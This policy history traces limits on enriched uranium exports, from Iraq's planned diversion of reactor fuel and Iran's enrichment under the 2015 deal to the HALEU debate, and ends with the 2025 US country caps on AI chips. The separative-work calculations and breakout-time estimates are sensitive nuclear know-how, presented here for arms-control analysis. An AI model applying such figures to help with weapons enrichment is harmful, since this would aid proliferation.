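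By Hafstad's formula, Iraq had enough uranium for about fourteen one-kiloton bombs, but its own designers expected to make one, and the difference is a fair measure of how cautious Hafstad's cap was. Albright assumes that an Iraqi weapon would have needed 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, more than six times Hafstad's figure, and the Iraqis would also have lost a good deal in processing. They planned to make the metal in buttons of about 250 grams to reduce the risk of an accidental chain reaction, and melting many small buttons together wastes more uranium than melting a few large ones. NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation, cites an IAEA estimate that Iraq could have extracted around 25 kilograms of HEU.

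Iraq did not need an unusually large number of reactors to reach this stock. Suppose a country had two reactors under the American rule of 1958, each with eight kilograms of U-235 in the core and another eight in fresh or cooling fuel. It would have held 32 kilograms, almost as much as Iraq's 175 elements contained before use.

### The crash programme of 1990–1991

The plan had three parts. In Project 601, chemists would dissolve the fuel elements and extract the uranium in the hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material by remote control) of a French-built laboratory at Tuwaitha. France had not intended the cells for recovering uranium, so the Iraqis replaced the equipment with their own. They had some practice from 1988, when they processed a used IRT-5000 fuel element that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards and recovered 920 grams of uranium and 2.26 grams of plutonium.

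Project 602 would turn the dissolved uranium into metal. A third group, at Rashdiya north of Baghdad, would use centrifuges to enrich the Soviet-supplied uranium to 93 percent, because half of it was used fuel and its average enrichment had fallen to about 70 percent. The centrifuge work was the furthest behind. The group needed about 50 centrifuges but had only about 20 acceptable rotors, and the United Nations embargo that followed the invasion kept it from buying more. It did not expect to feed uranium into the centrifuges until July 1991. The weapon designers therefore also worked out how to build a bomb with uranium enriched to less than 90 percent.

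Iraq planned to process one fuel element a day, starting with the 107 fresh and lightly irradiated ones, which contained 26 kilograms of uranium. Those would have taken three and a half months, and all 175 elements would have taken almost six months.

The inspection schedule suited this plan. Thorne (1992), who led one of the post-war missions, says in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the agency had been inspecting Tuwaitha twice a year. The Middle East Policy Council reports that Iraq intended to start diverting the fuel after the routine inspection of November 1990. The next visit would normally have come around May 1991. Project 601 was ready to handle radioactive fuel in mid-January, so by early May it could have dissolved all 107 of the easier elements.

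An inspector arriving in May would then have found most of the useful fuel gone, but Iraq would probably not yet have had a bomb. It still had to finish the explosive lenses that compress the uranium and the initiator that supplies the first neutrons. The IAEA's inspectors later concluded that Iraq could not have met the six-month deadline. Several of them thought it might have finished a device by the end of 1991, or even by the middle of the year, though Albright calls this estimate highly uncertain. Other governments might have had several months' warning, or only a few weeks, to stop a country that already had the uranium.

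The test never took place, because the Allied bombing campaign began on 17 January 1991, when Iraqi technicians had just cut the aluminium ends off one fresh element. The bombs destroyed most of Tuwaitha, including the hot cells, and Iraq never extracted any HEU from the fuel. The war over Kuwait, rather than inspection, stopped the plan, which the Allies did not know existed.

Inspectors did not discover the plan when they returned in May 1991 either. Thorne writes that they were surprised to find that the Iraqis had moved the irradiated HEU during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. The Iraqis readily showed them the place and helped with the measurements. The IAEA eventually accounted for all the safeguarded fuel, and by 1998 it could report that all weapon-usable material had left Iraq. Counting the fuel could not reveal an intention to use it, and the plan came to light only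 after Kamel defected in August 1995.

Iraq maintained that it had not considered diverting the fuel before it invaded Kuwait. Albright reports strong suspicions that diversion had been an option in Iraq's plans from the start, though no documents support them. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) leans towards Iraq's account. The missile that Iraq was designing for its first nuclear weapons would not have been ready until 1993, and work on a quicker substitute apparently began only in August or September 1990. If Iraq had always meant to have a bomb from reactor fuel in 1991, it should have started on the substitute much earlier. On this account, the government left the fuel alone for years and decided to divert it within about two weeks of the invasion.

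### Whether inspection and good faith were enough

The American exports appear to have a good record. India's first nuclear device, exploded in 1974, used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that ran on natural uranium, so a limit on enriched fuel would not have stopped India, or Israel at Dimona. In comments on GAO's draft, the US agencies responsible for the exports argued that HEU abroad was not a significant proliferation risk. They said that most of it was in used fuel, which few countries could process, and that most had gone to close allies or members of the NPT, with the rest scattered in small amounts.

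Later figures support this account of where the fuel was. Matos estimated that in January 1996 reactors and storage pools abroad would hold used or partly used American fuel that had originally contained about 3,300 kilograms of HEU. About 220 kilograms, or 7 percent, would be in developing countries. The estimate leaves out some unusual types of fuel, but it suggests that most of the trade was with rich countries that had either chosen not to build a bomb or, like Britain and France, already had one.

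The good record is better evidence that the United States chose its customers well than that the safeguards worked. If most recipients did not want a bomb, the fuel would have stayed in civilian use under almost any inspection system. The accounts are also incomplete, so the lack of a known diversion does not prove that none occurred.

Officials at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had been less reassured in 1978. They pointed out that fuel enriched to 90 percent was typically still at 80 percent or more after use, and that a few large hot cells could recover enough uranium for one or more weapons a year. Matos's estimates imply a lower average for used aluminium-based HEU fuel, about 61 percent. But by Hafstad's formula, a one-kiloton bomb would require less than five kilograms of uranium at 61 percent, compared with 31 kilograms at 20 percent. The officials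 also warned that an irresponsible government or a terrorist group might seize fuel even from a responsible country.

Iraq confirmed the point about hot cells twelve years later. It also weakened the agencies' argument that the fuel was safe where it was, because Iraq met most of their conditions. It was a member of the NPT, had a modest amount of fuel, and had irradiated about two-thirds of its HEU. Inspectors came twice a year, more often than they visited some of the reactors that worried GAO. These conditions kept the fuel safe only as long as the government did not want to use it, and a government can change its mind before a supplier has time to recover 175 fuel elements.

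A cap would have worked whatever the government wanted, but only if the suppliers had applied it together. The French fuel contained 12.3 kilograms of uranium at 93 percent enrichment, less than the 15 kilograms that Albright allows for one Iraqi weapon. The Soviet fuel was more plentiful, but much of it needed further enrichment to reach weapon grade. Together, the two stocks made a bomb by 1991 seem possible. A separate limit on each supplier's exports, like the American one of 1955, would not have prevented this unless it was low enough to allow for the other supplier's fuel.

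An enrichment ceiling would have done more than a cap to stop this plan. With 20 percent fuel, the two reactors would have needed somewhat more U-235, and Iraq would have had about 200 kilograms of uranium. By Hafstad's formula that is enough for six bombs, but Iraq's designers expected to need several times as much material as his formula allows. They would have had to enrich the uranium first, with centrifuges they had not managed to build, so the ceiling would have protected against the plan only until they succeeded. Iraq also had 69 used elements of Soviet fuel that had started at 10 percent enrichment, a grade that Hafstad considered safe in any quantity. These had originally contained 8.8 kilograms of U-235, more than the old American cap, and Iraq had a tentative plan to feed their uranium into its own enrichment plant.

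## The return of the 20 percent ceiling without the quantity cap (1978–2026)

In 1978 the United States began replacing the weapon-grade research fuel it had exported for twenty years. The new fuel was to be enriched to just under 20 percent, close to the ceiling of 1955, and in 1992 Congress wrote that ceiling into export law. The six-kilogram cap did not come back, mainly because regulators had come to regard uranium below 20 percent as useless for a bomb in any quantity. A ceiling alone is a strong barrier for a country that can only buy fuel, but it is much weaker once the country can enrich uranium, as Iran showed from 2010 with a research reactor that the United States had supplied.

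### Why the ceiling came back

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium, but it led the Ford and Carter administrations to re-examine all American nuclear exports, including HEU. The Carter administration announced that it would avoid new commitments to export significant quantities of HEU unless a project had exceptional merit and fuel of lower enrichment clearly would not work. The president would have to approve any supply of more than 15 kilograms, but this threshold did not limit how much a country could hold.

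In 1978 the Department of Energy started the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme at Argonne National Laboratory to develop fuel enriched to less than 20 percent. Existing reactors were to be able to use it for the same work with little loss of performance or added cost. Carter had also proposed the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study in which 66 countries took part. Its final report, in 1980, called 20 percent a "fully adequate isotopic barrier" to the use of uranium in weapons. If that was so, the quantity of uranium below 20 percent did not matter and a cap was unnecessary.

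Hafstad had thought quantity mattered for uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, but the AEC dropped his mass limit from its own security rules long before 1980. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) trace the change to a study the AEC organised in the mid-1960s. The study led to rules for American users that exempted uranium enriched below 20 percent, whatever the quantity, and the NRC adopted the same threshold in 1979. The reasoning is still classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest regulators thought that one research reactor held too little of this uranium for a practical weapon and that nobody would rob several reactors at once. The AEC's industry advisers also expected future power stations to run on plutonium, which would have made the risk from 20 percent uranium seem trivial.

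These assumptions about quantity were reasonable for research reactors, but the exemption was safe only while nobody used the material by the tonne.

The Tehran Research Reactor was typical of the reactors the programme set out to convert. The United States supplied the 5-megawatt pool reactor to Iran, and it started up in 1967. Its initial fuel contained about five kilograms of U-235 at 93 percent enrichment, more than twice the amount needed for a one-kiloton bomb by Hafstad's formula. After the 1979 revolution the United States stopped supplying fuel, and Iran had to find another source.

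### Fitting enough U-235 into the core

An operator who switches to low-enriched fuel but keeps the same core has to put more uranium into plates of the same size. If the fuel layer of a highly enriched plate contains 0.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, of which 0.74 grams is U-235, a low-enriched plate needs roughly 20 percent more U-235, or 0.89 grams. At 19.75 percent enrichment, that takes 4.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, almost six times as much.

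The alloys and compounds in use in the 1970s could not hold that much, so the programme looked for denser ones. The table gives approximate upper limits.

| Fuel layer | Uranium per cubic centimetre | U-235 per cubic centimetre at 19.75 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-aluminium compounds of the 1970s | 1.7 g | 0.3 g |
| Uranium oxide particles in aluminium | 3.2 g | 0.6 g |
| Uranium silicide particles in aluminium | 4.8 g | 0.9 g |
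| Uranium-molybdenum particles in aluminium | 8 g | 1.6 g |
| Solid uranium-molybdenum foil | 15 g | 3.0 g |

Uranium silicide became the standard replacement after the NRC approved it in 1988. It was dense enough for the reactor in the example and for most others of moderate power. Some reactors, such as the one in Tehran, could use less dense fuel. Argentina agreed in 1987 to convert the Tehran reactor and by 1993 had delivered about 116 kilograms of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, as oxide particles in aluminium, the same kind of material Hafstad had proposed in 1954.

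The conversion achieved the programme's aim of removing weapon-grade fuel from the reactor's future supply, although Argentina rather than the United States did the work. The quantity cap no longer applied, and the Argentine shipments contained about 23 kilograms of U-235, nearly four times the old limit. Iran could not enrich uranium at the time, so few people had reason to object.

The most powerful reactors need more U-235 in each plate than silicide can provide at 20 percent enrichment. Replacing a highly enriched plate that holds 1.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre requires one that holds about 8.5 grams. Engineers turned to uranium metal, which is far denser than silicide but swells and distorts under irradiation. Adding molybdenum makes it more stable.

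GAO described two versions in 2004. "Dispersion" fuel consists of small spheres of the alloy scattered in aluminium, while "monolithic" fuel is a thin solid sheet of the alloy. The dispersion fuel had just failed in tests, and Argonne officials called the failures the worst they had experienced in developing fuel. The officials postponed the dispersion fuel until at least 2010 and had no third fuel in development in case the monolithic one failed too.

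Twelve years later the fuel was still not ready. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the problem at Congress's request. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, they expected the new fuel for American reactors to take another 15 to 20 years. The monolithic design chosen in the United States was harder to manufacture than the dispersion fuel that European countries, South Korea and Russia were developing.

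The Academies also pointed out that, as an interim step, all but one of the high-performance reactors in the United States and Europe could probably run on existing silicide fuel at 45 percent enrichment or less. By Hafstad's formula, a one-kiloton bomb takes more than three times as much uranium at 45 percent as at 93 percent. Operators could have had much of the benefit years earlier, but they got little credit for partial reductions under a policy built around one threshold.

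Recent results are better. The reactor at Mol for which Belgium obtained its eight kilograms in 1956 is now called BR2. World Nuclear News' *Belgian research reactor tests high-performance LEU fuel* reports that three test assemblies of a new low-enriched fuel have performed successfully there, and the operator planned to convert the whole reactor in 2026 if it decided to keep it running. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *December 2025 Archives* (2025) record a successful test of low-enriched fuel for Germany's FRM-II. That reactor started up in 2004 with weapon-grade uranium in silicide plates, after the Clinton administration had tried to persuade Germany to redesign it. Silicide is a dense material developed to lower enrichment, but FRM-II's designers used it with HEU to get more neutrons.

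### Domestic rules, export law and medical isotopes

Reactor operators were not initially required to use the new fuel. American officials were asking foreign laboratories to accept higher costs and sometimes fewer neutrons, while reactors at American universities still used HEU. Foreign operators were more willing to accept these drawbacks if their competitors had to accept them too. In 1986 the NRC therefore required the research reactors it licensed to convert once suitable fuel existed and the federal government paid for the conversion.

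The rule did not cover the Department of Energy's own reactors, and the department was planning a large new one, the Advanced Neutron Source, that would run on HEU. The department dropped the project in 1995, mainly because of its cost. The rule also depended on federal money. In 2004 GAO found eight American reactors that could have converted but had not, because the department had not provided the estimated $5 million to $10 million needed for each.

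For foreign reactors, the United States could refuse to supply more HEU. Congress made this a legal requirement in October 1992 through an amendment by Representative Charles Schumer. Under the text in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H. R. 776* (1992), the NRC may license an export of HEU for a research reactor only on three conditions:

- No fuel or target below 20 percent can be used in that reactor.
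- The recipient promises to switch when one becomes available.
- The US government is actively developing one.

The law also says that a fuel "can be used" if the Department of Energy's programme has qualified it and the reactor can carry out the large majority of its experiments and isotope production without a large percentage increase in total operating costs. An operator therefore could not refuse to convert because of a small loss of performance. The amendment does not limit how much HEU a shipment may contain or a recipient may hold. It put pressure on reactor operators to stop using the material, whereas the 1955 cap had limited what a government could do with it.

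American HEU exports had already fallen from nearly 700 kilograms in 1978 to about 160 kilograms in 1990, and there were none in 1995 or 1996. The law had less effect on operators who already had enough HEU. In 2004, 20 foreign reactors still used American HEU although they could have converted, and GAO found that the operators of 14 had no plans to do so. These operators generally had enough HEU, and they did not want to pay for the change or could not afford it. The missing cap had weakened the new ceiling, because a limit on holdings in the 1960s would have left these operators more dependent on new shipments and so easier to persuade.

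Congress loosened the law in 2005 with an amendment by Senator Richard Burr, which allowed HEU exports to producers of molybdenum-99 in several countries without requiring them to convert. Doctors use its decay product in millions of scans, but producers cannot stockpile molybdenum-99 because half of it decays in less than three days. According to the *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection*, one reason for the amendment was to protect the supply, because there were few producers and an unexpected reactor shutdown could cause a worldwide shortage.

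The exception covered a lot of material. GAO had estimated that six producers used 85 kilograms of HEU a year, about three of the IAEA's significant quantities. Large producers also had reason to keep the exception, since they had built expensive plants around HEU targets, and low-enriched targets create more waste. But in 2010 a consortium from South Africa and Australia began supplying the United States with isotopes from low-enriched targets, which weakened the argument that medicine needed HEU. In 2012 Congress set an end date for the exports, and the ban took effect in January 2022. World Nuclear News' *Mo-99 production reaches non-proliferation milestone* quotes NNSA head Jill Hruby as saying that all major producers can now work without HEU targets.

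### How many reactors have converted

By July 2004, after 26 years, 39 of the 105 reactors in the programme had converted or were converting. By 2025, 111 reactors had been converted or confirmed shut down since 1978, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). The latest was a critical assembly at Kyoto University. South Korea helped make uranium-molybdenum powder for it, and the French company Framatome pressed the powder into small plates. A critical assembly runs at almost no power, so its conversion is weak evidence that the same material will survive in a high-power reactor.

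The most recent worldwide count of reactors still running on HEU is from 2020. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reported that the IAEA had counted 72, with another 71 converted and 28 shut down. If NNSA and the IAEA count reactors the same way, about 60 were left at the end of 2025, but their rules may differ. Conversion work continues on some of them. In January 2026 American and Kazakh specialists met to discuss new fuel for Kazakhstan's IGR reactor, according to the National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026).

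These totals overstate how much HEU has been removed. The National Academies objected in 2016 that the programme counted a reactor as converted once it had one low-enriched element in its core, even if HEU remained in the core or in storage. A few large reactors also use most of the material. By GAO's figures, the 39 reactors that had converted by 2004 had once used about 240 kilograms of HEU a year, while the other 66 still used more than 800 kilograms. Many of the remaining reactors are beyond American influence. Russia had more than 40 percent of them in 2016 and could have converted most of those fairly easily, but it did not treat conversion as a priority.

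Even so, the programme reduced a risk that inspection could not remove. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) describes guards, locks and accounting as "by definition impermanent and potentially imperfect". A government or thief that takes 20 percent fuel still has to enrich it further, or gather a great deal of it, before it is much use in a weapon.

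### How much enrichment work is left at 20 percent

Enrichment plants measure effort in separative work units (SWU). The unit depends on the amounts of uranium going in and coming out, and on how far the plant has separated the isotopes. To calculate it, engineers give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on its enrichment x, as a fraction:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

The work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the total value of what enters:

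SWU = P × V(x<sub>p</sub>) + W × V(x<sub>w</sub>) − F × V(x<sub>f</sub>)

P, W and F are the masses in kilograms of the enriched product, the depleted leftovers (called tails) and the feed. A plant that starts with natural uranium at 0.711 percent U-235 and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails needs 218 kilograms of feed and 193 units of work to make one kilogram at 90 percent. If it stops at 20 percent, it has 4.6 kilograms of uranium and has done 174 of those 193 units.

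| Starting material | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90 percent | Work still to do | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 SWU | None |
| 3.67 percent | 27 kg | 69 SWU | 64 percent |
| 5 percent | 19 kg | 56 SWU | 71 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98 percent |

Early enrichment takes the most effort because the plant has to process so much material. By the time the uranium reaches 20 percent, the plant has removed 214 of the 217 kilograms it will eventually discard.

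The IAEA's significant quantity of HEU is about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. A plant with a capacity of 4,500 SWU a year would need more than fourteen months to make that much from natural uranium, but only about six weeks if it started with 126 kilograms enriched to 20 percent. Such a plant is small by commercial standards, since fuel for a single large power reactor requires more than 100,000 SWU a year.

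Fuel enriched to 20 percent is still a long way from weapon-grade uranium for a country with no working enrichment plant, such as Iraq in 1990. A country with a plant can enrich the fuel further, and because some of the work is already done, the size of its stock determines how many bombs it can make quickly. A 20 percent ceiling, once sufficient by itself, therefore needs a quantity cap as well when the country has a plant.

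### Iran's fuel for the Tehran reactor

By 2009 Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz was enriching uranium to about 3.5 percent, and the Tehran reactor was running out of Argentine fuel. Iran asked the IAEA for help buying more. That October, the United States, Russia and France offered a swap. Iran would send about 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium abroad, Russia would enrich it to just under 20 percent, and France would make it into about 120 kilograms of reactor fuel.

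The swap would have kept the reactor running while reducing Iran's stock below what it needed for a bomb. Iran accepted it in principle, then asked to hand over the material inside Iran, at the same time as it received the fuel, because it did not trust the other side to deliver. The talks failed. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent, saying it needed to fuel the reactor. Brazil and Turkey brokered a similar swap in May, but by then Iran's stock had grown, and it intended to keep enriching to 20 percent regardless. The United States rejected the arrangement.

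Iran did need fuel for the reactor, which made medical isotopes, and it loaded some of its own in 2012. Because American policy since 1978 had made 20 percent the accepted grade for research reactors, Iran could present its work as ordinary civilian practice. The amount it made is harder to explain. By January 2014 Iran had produced about 450 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to up to 20 percent, containing some 300 kilograms of uranium. At the rate the reactor had used the 116 kilograms from Argentina, which lasted about 17 years, this was enough for more than 40 years, though Iran said it planned to build more reactors. If enriched further, the same uranium would have supplied more than two significant quantities.

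Other governments began to pay attention to the size of the stock again. In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough 20 percent enriched uranium for a bomb, which analysts put at about 240 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. Iran stayed below that amount by converting part of its output to oxide for reactor fuel. It would have had to convert the oxide back before enriching it further. An Israeli threat of force had set an informal quantity cap, which Iran appears to have observed.

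### The paired limits of 2015

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran reached with six powers and the European Union in July 2015, again combined an enrichment ceiling with a quantity cap. For 15 years, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or hold more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level. It could keep its existing 20 percent uranium only as fuel plates for the Tehran reactor and had to dilute or export the rest. For the first ten years, it could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type.

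The hexafluoride contains about 203 kilograms of uranium and 7.4 kilograms of U-235, a little more than the American cap of 1955. The resemblance is probably a coincidence. Hafstad worked out how much uranium a designer could put directly into a bomb, while the negotiators of 2015 wanted to lengthen the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one, and American officials aimed for at least a year.

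The separative work formula shows how much each limit contributed. The centrifuges could do roughly 4,500 separative work units (SWU) a year. The times below are for making one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 percent, with natural uranium making up any shortfall in the enriched stock.

| Enrichment ceiling | Stock capped at 7.4 kg of U-235 | No cap on the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67 percent | 12 months | 5 months |
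| 20 percent | 10 to 11 months | 6 weeks |

The enrichment ceiling makes much more difference with a large stock than with a small one, because with a small stock the plant has to start almost from scratch anyway. But even the lower ceiling gives only five months with a large stock. The quantity cap was therefore more important than the ceiling, though it worked only together with the limit on centrifuges. With ten times as many centrifuges, Iran would have needed just over a month even under both the cap and the ceiling. The estimates exclude the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and build the weapon. They also do not cover a secret plant, which the deal addressed through inspection.

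Unlike the cap of 1955, these limits applied to material Iran made itself, so no supplier could enforce them by refusing to ship. They lasted only as long as both sides kept to the agreement. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018. In July 2019 Iran exceeded first the quantity cap and then the enrichment ceiling. It returned to 20 percent in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April. In 2022 it made about two kilograms of the 60 percent uranium into targets for producing isotopes in the Tehran reactor. The United States had exported HEU for isotope targets until shortly before then.

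When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten significant quantities after further enrichment. American aircraft bombed the main enrichment sites later that month. Trump and Iran signed a memorandum on 18 June 2026 but left the final agreement to further negotiation. Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, argues that Iran would need firm guarantees that the United States will not unilaterally reimpose sanctions while Iran meets its conditions.

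### Reactor fuel just under 20 percent, by the tonne

The assumption that this grade of uranium would stay in small research cores no longer holds. Companies are designing power reactors around high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to more than 5 or 10 percent, depending on the definition, but less than 20 percent. More U-235 in each kilogram allows a smaller core or a longer time between refuellings. Most of the new designs would use between hundreds of kilograms and tens of tonnes of HALEU, according to Lyman (2025), *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*.

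A tonne of HALEU at 19.75 percent could supply about eight significant quantities if the recipient converted the fuel back to gas and enriched it further. The plant in the earlier example would finish the work in about eleven months. This risk exists whether or not anyone could make a bomb directly from HALEU.

The June 2024 Science article was about using HALEU directly in a bomb. Kemp and colleagues warned that if HALEU became a standard fuel, countries that had it could be "only days away from a bomb". They wanted independent experts to check any government review of the risk, because the Department of Energy was funding HALEU reactors and so had a conflict of interest. In the meantime, they favoured limiting the enrichment of power reactor fuel to less than 10 or 12 percent.

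As an alternative, the article proposed a rule based on quantity. Security regulations place HALEU in Category II at most, which requires guards to be able to detect a theft early. Under the proposal, large enough amounts would move to Category I, which requires guards to prevent theft, as they must for weapon-grade uranium. Lyman's later paper considers where to set that amount. Such a threshold would bring back part of Hafstad's reasoning, since danger would again be judged by mass as well as enrichment. But it would apply to each site and deal mainly with thieves, because extra guards can't stop the government that employs them from taking the fuel.

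American Nuclear Society (2024) replied that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It credited IAEA inspections and objected to any change the United States made without the agency's other members. The record is a good argument for inspection but little evidence about power reactors, because a research core holds only tens of kilograms. Iraq's tentative plan to feed used 10 percent fuel into an enrichment plant is also a partial exception to that record, since the fuel was HALEU by the society's own definition.

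The costs of a lower ceiling are a stronger objection. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, point out that governments already accept some risk from civilian nuclear power, including from the plutonium in used fuel, and ask that risk and benefit be weighed the same way here. The Science article had predicted "only modest economic consequences" for many designs. Cosgrove and Read trace this to a workshop on microreactors, the smallest kind, and argue that the prediction does not apply to larger reactors.

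By their account, larger reactors that use fuel in coated particles could run on uranium enriched to less than 10 percent, but smaller ones could not. Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down, need more than 12 percent if they run on uranium. Under a lower ceiling, designers of fast reactors would have to abandon them or fuel them with plutonium, which might be worse for proliferation. This is a serious argument against a universal limit of 10 or 12 percent, but not against stricter security for large stocks, which would let the same reactors run at a higher cost.

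Outsiders cannot settle how usable HALEU is in a weapon, because the best evidence is secret. Hruby wrote in January 2025 that NNSA had regularly evaluated the risks but that its reports were largely classified. Kemp and colleagues cite J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, who told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent was usable in weapons. Cosgrove and Read quote another part of that testimony, in which Mark called the penalties of such a design "quite tremendous".

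### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The US government went ahead with HALEU while the dispute continued. In May 2025 Trump signed executive orders to speed up construction of advanced reactors. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $900 million each to General Matter and American Centrifuge Operating to produce HALEU in the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026). General Matter applied in September for a licence to build an enrichment plant in Kentucky and plans to seek permission to make HALEU there in 2027.

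GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) reports that estimates of how much fuel the new reactors will need vary, and that supply may fall short in the near term. GAO also found that the department had not documented an analysis of whether its awards were large enough to achieve the expansion it wanted.

Until new plants open, much of the material is coming from the programmes that reduced the use of HEU. NNSA's non-proliferation office dilutes surplus weapon-grade uranium to make HALEU for industry. In March 2026 it brought 1.7 tonnes of HALEU to the United States from a closed Japanese research facility, the responsible office's largest international uranium shipment to date, according to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026). NNSA will process the uranium and make it available for advanced reactors. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports that a third round of allocations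 in July went to a planned nuclear-powered mission to Mars and a microreactor for the US Air Force.

The Department of Energy (2025) asked Congress to fund reactor conversion and the recovery of HALEU in the same budget request. NNSA sees no conflict between the two goals, because each reactor that gives up HEU for HALEU makes weapon-grade uranium less common. The gain is clear when a research reactor switches from 93 percent fuel, but a new power reactor that uses HALEU runs on more enriched uranium than the ordinary 5 percent fuel it replaces.

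NNSA also helps American companies design reactors that inspectors can monitor easily, partly so that the companies can compete for foreign customers. The 1992 export restriction covers only uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, so it would not stop them from selling HALEU abroad. According to the Arms Control Association, such sales would still need export approval and safeguards, and the United States is still writing its domestic rules for producing, transporting and using the fuel commercially.

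## Country caps on advanced AI chips (2025–2026)

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have limited how much AI computing power most countries could buy. Like the six-kilogram cap of 1955, the limit applied to what a country held. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule. No country now has a fixed total, and current limits apply instead to the performance of individual chips, to sales to China, and to the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

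### Three groups of countries

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, linked in a cluster and running for months. The chips are physical goods that few companies can make, so a government can control them much more easily than it can control software.

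The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports, had restricted sales to China since October 2022. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement to the whole world and then relaxed it for favoured buyers. It sorted countries into three groups:

- **Close allies.** Companies based in 18 places, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips for use there without a licence or a limit. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group.
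- **Embargoed countries.** BIS would normally refuse licences for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. It would also refuse companies based in those countries, wherever they wanted to install the chips.
- **The middle group.** Every other country received an allocation of computing power.

*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and the Gulf states in the middle group. That group also included 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

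### How the country allocation worked

Each country in the middle group, whatever its size, could install chips with a combined performance of up to 790 million units between 2025 and the end of 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this as about 50,000 advanced chips. BIS could up to double a country's allocation if its government gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the technology.

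An exporter would apply for a licence and attach a purchase order showing how much computing power the customer was buying. BIS would presume approval until the country's licences added up to its allocation, and after that it would refuse. Licences generally lasted one year, which would have made it harder for a buyer to reserve part of the allocation without using it. BIS also set up a public dashboard so companies could see how much of each country's allocation was left.

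Chips that broke, left the country or were resold no longer counted toward the cap. BIS could add up licences from its own files, but to subtract these chips it would have needed information from their owners. The rule was also unclear about what period the cap covered. It set a single limit on installed chips up to the end of 2027, but under its licensing provisions BIS would add up the computing power licensed "in a given calendar year". Chips installed before January 2025 did not count, which gave an advantage to countries that had bought early.

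### Measuring computing power

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which it adopted in October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two ordinary operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip can usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying the rate by the bit length cancels this out. If the results differ at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

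Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gives its H100 a peak rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each multiplication and addition separately, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing 790 million by 15,832 gives about 49,900 chips, which matches the White House's figure. (Nvidia also advertises rates twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but TPP ignores these.)

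| Nvidia chip | Peak rate used for TPP | TPP | Chips in a country allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 15,832 | 49,900 |
| B200 (2024) | 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 36,000 | 21,900 |
| B300 (2025) | 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second | 60,000 | 13,200 |

A country that waited for better chips could therefore buy far fewer of them, though in principle their total computing power would be the same. However, the B300 reaches its high score with 4-bit numbers, which are too imprecise for much of training. At 8 bits it performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second, so an allocation used for B300s would provide about a third less 8-bit computing power than one used for H100s.

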